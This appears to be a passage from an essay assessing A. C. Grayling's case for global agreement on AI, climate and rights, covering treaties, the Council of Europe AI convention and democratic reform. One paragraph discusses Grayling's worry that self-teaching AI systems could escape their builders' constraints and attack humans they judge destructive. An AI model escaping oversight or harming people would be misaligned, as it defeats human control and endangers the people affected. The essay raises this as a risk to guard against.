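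These requests do not refute Grayling's Law, even though they come from people who profit from the technology they want restrained. The Law predicts what people will do, and the companies have kept building. Asking for common limits is also in a company's interest, as in the two-state example, where both sides do better if neither builds. A company gives up much less if everyone slows down than if it slows down alone. To refute the Law, a company would have to stop while its rivals carried on.

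The less flattering explanation is that rules protect established companies from newcomers who can't afford to comply. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". The waiting period doesn't fit that charge well, because it would stop the leading company first and let its rivals catch up a little, although they would face the same wait when they reached the same point.

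Bourgon told Greenberg in May that AI companies sometimes sound as if they want a lot of regulation, but that their lobbyists seem to be trying very hard to avoid it. He didn't think the companies' warnings about AI were just advertising, because the people in charge had been worried about it long before they ran these companies. Oil companies have shown a similar gap between their public statements and their lobbying. ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax for years, but in 2021 one of its lobbyists told undercover Greenpeace reporters that no such tax would pass and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive disowned the remarks. We can tell whether AI companies mean what they say by watching what their lobbyists do when a legislature takes up a bill that would slow the companies down.

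The employees are harder to explain by self-interest, because many of them own shares in their employers and a slowdown could cost them money. But they have little power to stop the work, and the Law is about people who have that power.

Meanwhile the companies have accepted a milder, voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Companies can accept such terms without breaking Grayling's Law because both steps cost little compared with training a new model. The accord also gives American companies no assurance about their Chinese rivals.

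### Grayling's later views

Grayling has since said more about AI systems as a danger in themselves. He told Jacobsen in *Humanism, Dennett, and AI* that the arrival of chatbots felt as if "a bomb has landed among us", with too much smoke to see clearly. He expected many good things and many bad ones, and saw few sensible ways of managing the technology. He worried, among other things, that students would lose the benefit of doing their own thinking.

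Grayling also suggested that developers should build into AI systems a bar on harming people and the environment. A single company could adopt this technical remedy without waiting for a treaty, and it goes beyond the book's call for global agreement. He saw a risk that systems that teach themselves might escape their builders' constraints, and that a system that set out to combat harm might conclude that human beings are the most destructive thing on the planet. He passes over the difference between a system that must not do harm and one that aims to reduce it. The second might have a reason to attack people if it judged them destructive, but the first would not. It therefore matters a great deal which kind developers build, and whether it stays as they built it.

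In the article *Philosophy Has Been*, Grayling and Ball (2024), colleagues at Northeastern University London, argue that engineers can't solve alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, on their own. They describe it as a social problem as well as a technical one, which needs lawyers, policymakers, philosophers, social scientists and ordinary users. They start from OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give a new team a fifth of its computing resources to work on aligning AI systems that surpass human abilities. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

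## Human rights, shared values and democracy as the basis for agreement

Signing treaties and aligning AI with human values would both be easier if everyone had the same values. In the book's fourth chapter, Grayling argues against moral relativism, which would leave no standard that binds everyone. According to Heath, Grayling holds that morality is universal because it is based on the nervous system all humans share. His reasoning seems to be that people everywhere feel pain, fear and hunger, so some things are bad for anyone. In his essay, Grayling uses Achilles' grief for Patroclus to make a similar point.

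The argument works best for physical suffering. Female genital mutilation hurts a girl whatever her parents believe, and Macwhirter quotes Grayling's remark in the book that he finds it "incomprehensible" that people can tolerate it and yet want to kill someone for printing cartoons. But parents who have a daughter cut usually know that it hurts and think it is worth the pain, often because she might not find a husband otherwise. To answer them, Grayling needs evidence that the harm outweighs the benefit, or a principle that nobody may do this to a child who can't consent. Facts about the nervous system don't establish either one, nor do they show why people who want to avoid their own pain should spare a stranger's.

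Grayling considers a pessimistic view he associates with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought liberal values such as liberty and equality would always compete. On this view, the best we can hope for is endless negotiation, with frequent conflict. Grayling replies that people should look for common ground before accepting this. Finding it would not prove Berlin wrong, though, because people who share two values can still rank them differently. For example, rich and poor countries all want prosperity and a stable climate, but they may disagree about which matters more.

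Relativists believe that right and wrong depend on culture, so they have no grounds to condemn a culture for persecuting dissenters if its own standards allow it. Yet some people defend relativism because they think it encourages tolerance. Heath reports that Grayling admires the wish for mutual respect but thinks postmodernism offers no guidance for dealing with real problems. Grayling therefore sets limits to what people should tolerate, and Heath sees more hope for global agreement in these limits than in Grayling's plans for democracy. Macwhirter is less impressed. He quotes the book's claim that Muslims are "the least generally tolerant", which some readers might find ethnocentric. The claim is also a poor way to seek agreement with the world's nearly two billion Muslims.

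Relativism may also matter less to Grayling's project than he thinks, because relativists can still sign and keep treaties. Nor does believing in objective moral truth prevent people from going to war over what it is.

### The Universal Declaration

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the nearest thing to a written universal ethics. According to Macwhirter, Grayling broadly supports it but acknowledges that many people now regard such rights as a "Western imperialist notion". Macwhirter complains that Grayling does little to resolve the conflict.

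The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in Paris on 10 December 1948. The United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) records 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. Honduras and Yemen did not vote. Six of the abstaining states were communist: the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. South Africa abstained because of the provisions on racial discrimination, according to EBSCO. Saudi Arabia objected to equal rights in marriage and to the freedom to change one's religion.

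Much of this record is evidence against the charge that the West imposed the Universal Declaration. Afghanistan, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria and Turkey voted for it. The Indian delegate Hansa Mehta is widely credited with changing "All men" to "All human beings" in the first article (Malay Mail, 2023). Cançado Trindade, in *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, records that a committee of the Assembly spent 81 meetings on the draft and received 168 proposed amendments, so delegates had plenty of opportunity to object.

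However, only four African states belonged to the UN at the time, and one of them was South Africa. Britain, France and Belgium voted for universal rights while they ruled much of the continent.

In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale rejects the claim, sometimes made by defenders of the Declaration, that a 1947 UNESCO survey of thinkers around the world proved that every culture already accepted the principles behind human rights. In the archives, he found 22 replies that UNESCO had left out of its 1949 book, along with letters from people who refused to take part. One contributor was the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, whose statement for the American Anthropological Association stressed how much cultures differ. The Indian politician Humayun Kabir took the opposite view, writing in a reply quoted in The UNESCO Courier that the days of "divergent conceptions of human rights are gone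 for good".

Kabir was too optimistic. In the 1990s the Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan argued that the extent of people's rights depends on their history. Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, dismissed this argument as an excuse for authoritarian rule.

Grayling needs governments to accept his principles, and a government can refuse to sign anything it considers foreign, even if the principle behind it is right. Its citizens may disagree with that refusal. Heath answers the charge that Grayling's position is too Western by pointing out that people often demonstrate against controlling regimes, which suggests that people outside the West also want a say in how they are governed.

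### Agreed rules without agreed reasons

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part in UNESCO's work on rights, thought people could agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* retells a story from his 1951 book *Man and the State*. Someone at a meeting was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a common list of rights. They replied that they agreed on the rights "provided we are not asked why". Maritain admitted this was very little, but Gardner quotes him as saying it was "enough to undertake a great work".

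Dissent's *A World Consensus on Human Rights?* links the same idea to John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which each group accepts the common norms for its own reasons. For example, a Buddhist might oppose torture out of compassion, while a Christian might oppose it out of a belief that God made the victim.

Grayling's essay calls for a "higher ideological unity acceptable to all", but global agreement may not require it. Governments phased out CFCs without such unity because the treaty served their interests. Agreed rules can work when every party gains from the others' restraint and can check that the others are keeping their word.

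A government that tortures its own citizens gains little when its neighbour stops torturing, so the neighbour can't enforce a treaty against torture by threatening to start again. Rights treaties therefore depend on shared values or outside pressure far more than arms treaties do.

Disagreement about reasons also comes back when people apply an old rule to a new case. In 2018 the UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that the right to life requires some access to abortion. Angelus News, a Catholic publication, considers this a threat to the consensus of 1948. Both sides accept a right to life, but they disagree about what it protects. AI produces new cases quickly, so an AI treaty might need reinterpreting every few years, and parties that had agreed only on its wording would soon argue about its purpose.

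### Do treaties change what governments do?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on whether international treaties work. They searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. In Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, his co-author Mathieu Poirier explained that only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies.

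The studies measured different things, from trade to child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which shows how far the result lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. The statistic is a better guide to whether a treaty had an effect than to how large the effect was.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian crises or the sea. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies associated it with worse human rights practices and more child labour, and found no improvement in health. A trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with less child labour.

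Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

These findings are weaker than they look. Countries choose which treaties to join, and a government may accept penalties mainly when it already intends to comply. Every UN member except the US has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have almost no countries outside the treaty to use for comparison. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child mortality and vaccination, mentions earlier work that found a small benefit for measles vaccination. It also notes that some states ratify rights treaties to avoid criticism, without intending to keep them. An average can also hide a success like the Montreal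 Protocol, although that treaty's trade restrictions are the kind of enforcement the researchers recommend.

Even so, the study casts doubt on the hope that a statement of shared values will be enough. Treaties negotiated by more countries also seemed to have less effect, which is a problem for a plan that needs global agreement. More encouragingly for Grayling, effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change what governments regard as normal behaviour, and may matter more than the legal obligation.

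### The convention on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council describes this Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first binding treaty of its kind. Eunews (2024) reported that the treaty covers the entire life cycle of an AI system. Parties must assess and manage risks to human rights and provide remedies when the use of AI violates someone's rights.

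The convention opened for signature in September 2024 but is not yet in force. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty register entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. The US signed in 2024 but has not ratified. China and Russia have not signed. India and Brazil, both democracies, have not signed either, so being a democracy does not guarantee support.

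The convention does not cover national defence, which excludes lethal autonomous weapons. It also lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, which build most of the advanced systems. A party can apply the convention's principles directly to companies, as Norway has promised to do, or take "other appropriate measures", the option Ukraine chose. The EU will rely on its AI Act.

Parties will report to one another on what they have done, but the convention has no sanctions for those that break it. Poirier and Hoffman's evidence suggests that this is a serious weakness. The AI Act allows heavy fines, which give companies in the EU a reason to comply that the convention does not.

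### Better democracy

Grayling's remedy is to change who influences governments. Macwhirter lists the book's proposals: proportional representation, in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes, along with compulsory voting from the age of 16 and better civic education. In his UNSW Centre for Ideas lecture, Grayling put more emphasis on deliberative democracy, in which participants start with reliable information and agree on ground rules, above all to listen to one another before giving their own opinions. He said that in studies such groups matured, changed their views and reached joint conclusions, much as juries do. He wants there to be enough of these citizens' assemblies to influence national policy.

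A jury has an advantage over these assemblies because courts exclude jurors with a stake in the case, whereas everyone in an assembly on fuel taxes has one. Assemblies can still reach bold conclusions. In France in 2020, 150 randomly chosen citizens made 149 proposals for cutting emissions. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without a filter", but the law that followed left out or weakened many of them. The government balked at the cost, as the corollary to Grayling's Law would predict.

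Australia is another test, because it has had compulsory voting since the 1920s and elects its Senate by proportional representation. Yet Jeremy Moss, the philosopher who joined Grayling on stage in Sydney, called the previous federal government a tremendous barrier to climate action. He was more encouraged by the states and territories, which had all set their own targets.

Grayling argues in the book that proportional representation produces coalitions, which have to compromise and so are less likely to enact extreme policies. Macwhirter replies that extremists often hold the balance of power under such systems. His examples include the Progress Party in Norway, the True Finns, and small ultra-orthodox parties in Israel. He also thinks months of bargaining in Germany produce stale governments that have lost their principles.

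In the lecture, Grayling defended slow coalition bargaining. The Dutch voted in the spring of 2021 and had no agreement until December, which he called "a damn good thing" because the parties had to work out what they could do together. The resulting government fell in July 2023 in a dispute over asylum. Geert Wilders's far-right party then came first with less than a quarter of the vote and in 2024 entered a coalition government that lasted eleven months. This only partly supports Macwhirter, because Wilders's partners refused to make him prime minister and he shelved his plans to ban mosques and the Koran.

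Toby Walsh, an expert on autonomous weapons, sent in a question about two faults of democracy: the tyranny of the majority, and the failure to count the costs that a decision imposes on others (externalities). Grayling answered that no society has a natural majority, only minorities that form temporary coalitions at elections, and that proportional representation lets more of them be heard. That is true of many countries but not of deeply divided ones. In Northern Ireland, Unionists won every election to the regional parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended it in 1972, including the first two, which used proportional representation. Grayling could also have answered that minorities need rights that no majority can remove, as they did in Northern Ireland.

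Answering the question about externalities, Moss said that Australia harms other populations both by exporting fossil fuels and by using them. This is the more important half of Walsh's question for global agreement, because better democracy can stop a government from serving coal companies against its citizens' interests but can't make those citizens care about foreigners. Suppose that all ten states in the earlier emissions example become perfect democracies, with well-informed voters who care only about their own country. Each state still loses more by cutting its emissions than it gets back, so its voters will oppose the cut.

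When asked how to build a culture that breaks his Law, Grayling conceded that philosophers overrate reason and that feelings usually move people. He proposed to "educate the sentiment" by combining argument with stories about what happens to individuals. Earlier in the lecture he had described women who can't swim and have to look after children and elderly relatives in a flood, which is the sort of example he needs.

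Heath finds the final chapter close to utopian but a useful basis for debate. Grayling also called his ideas "a bit utopian" in the lecture. Many countries already have one or more of the reforms, so the utopian part is the expectation that they will make voters put humanity ahead of their own country.

### World unity without world government

Grayling jokingly told his Australian audience to imagine a world government run by Boris Johnson or Scott Morrison, who had recently been the prime ministers of Britain and Australia. His serious point was that nobody could move abroad to escape a bad world government.

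Grayling thinks that national governments acting together could still bring multinational companies and media empires "to heel". Some evidence for this came in 2021, when more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. If one country charges less, others can collect the difference, so a tax haven gains little by holding out. The agreement does not require a world government or a universal ethics. But in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules after the US threatened to retaliate, so a powerful state can weaken even a well-designed agreement.

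### States that are not democracies

China produces more than a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and is one of the two leading countries in AI. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Agreements on climate and weapons need at least one of these countries and often both, but neither government answers to voters in a free election, and proportional representation in Britain won't change that. If global agreement has to wait until China is a democracy, it may come too late to prevent the harms Grayling fears.

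Outside pressure has limits as well. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022). Poirier and Hoffman count expulsion as a form of enforcement, but in this case it also meant that Russians could no longer take new abuses by their government to the European Court of Human Rights.

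Democracies have nevertheless made agreements with dictatorships that held for decades. Under a 1987 treaty, the US and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Neither side had to accept the other's political system. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the US withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Democracies are also not always the more reliable partners, since a new government can abandon an agreement its predecessor signed, as the US has done twice with the Paris Agreement.

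Grayling could therefore drop the requirement that every party be a democracy and settle for agreed rules with inspection. He could no longer argue that governments will cooperate because their citizens want them to, but he would not have to give up on rights. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords, mainly because the accords recognised Europe's post-war borders. They also contained promises on human rights, and the following year a group of dissidents in Moscow began to document how their government was breaking them. The authorities jailed or exiled many of the group's members, but similar groups spread to other communist countries. In this case the agreement came before democracy and helped people to demand it, which is the reverse of the order Grayling expects.
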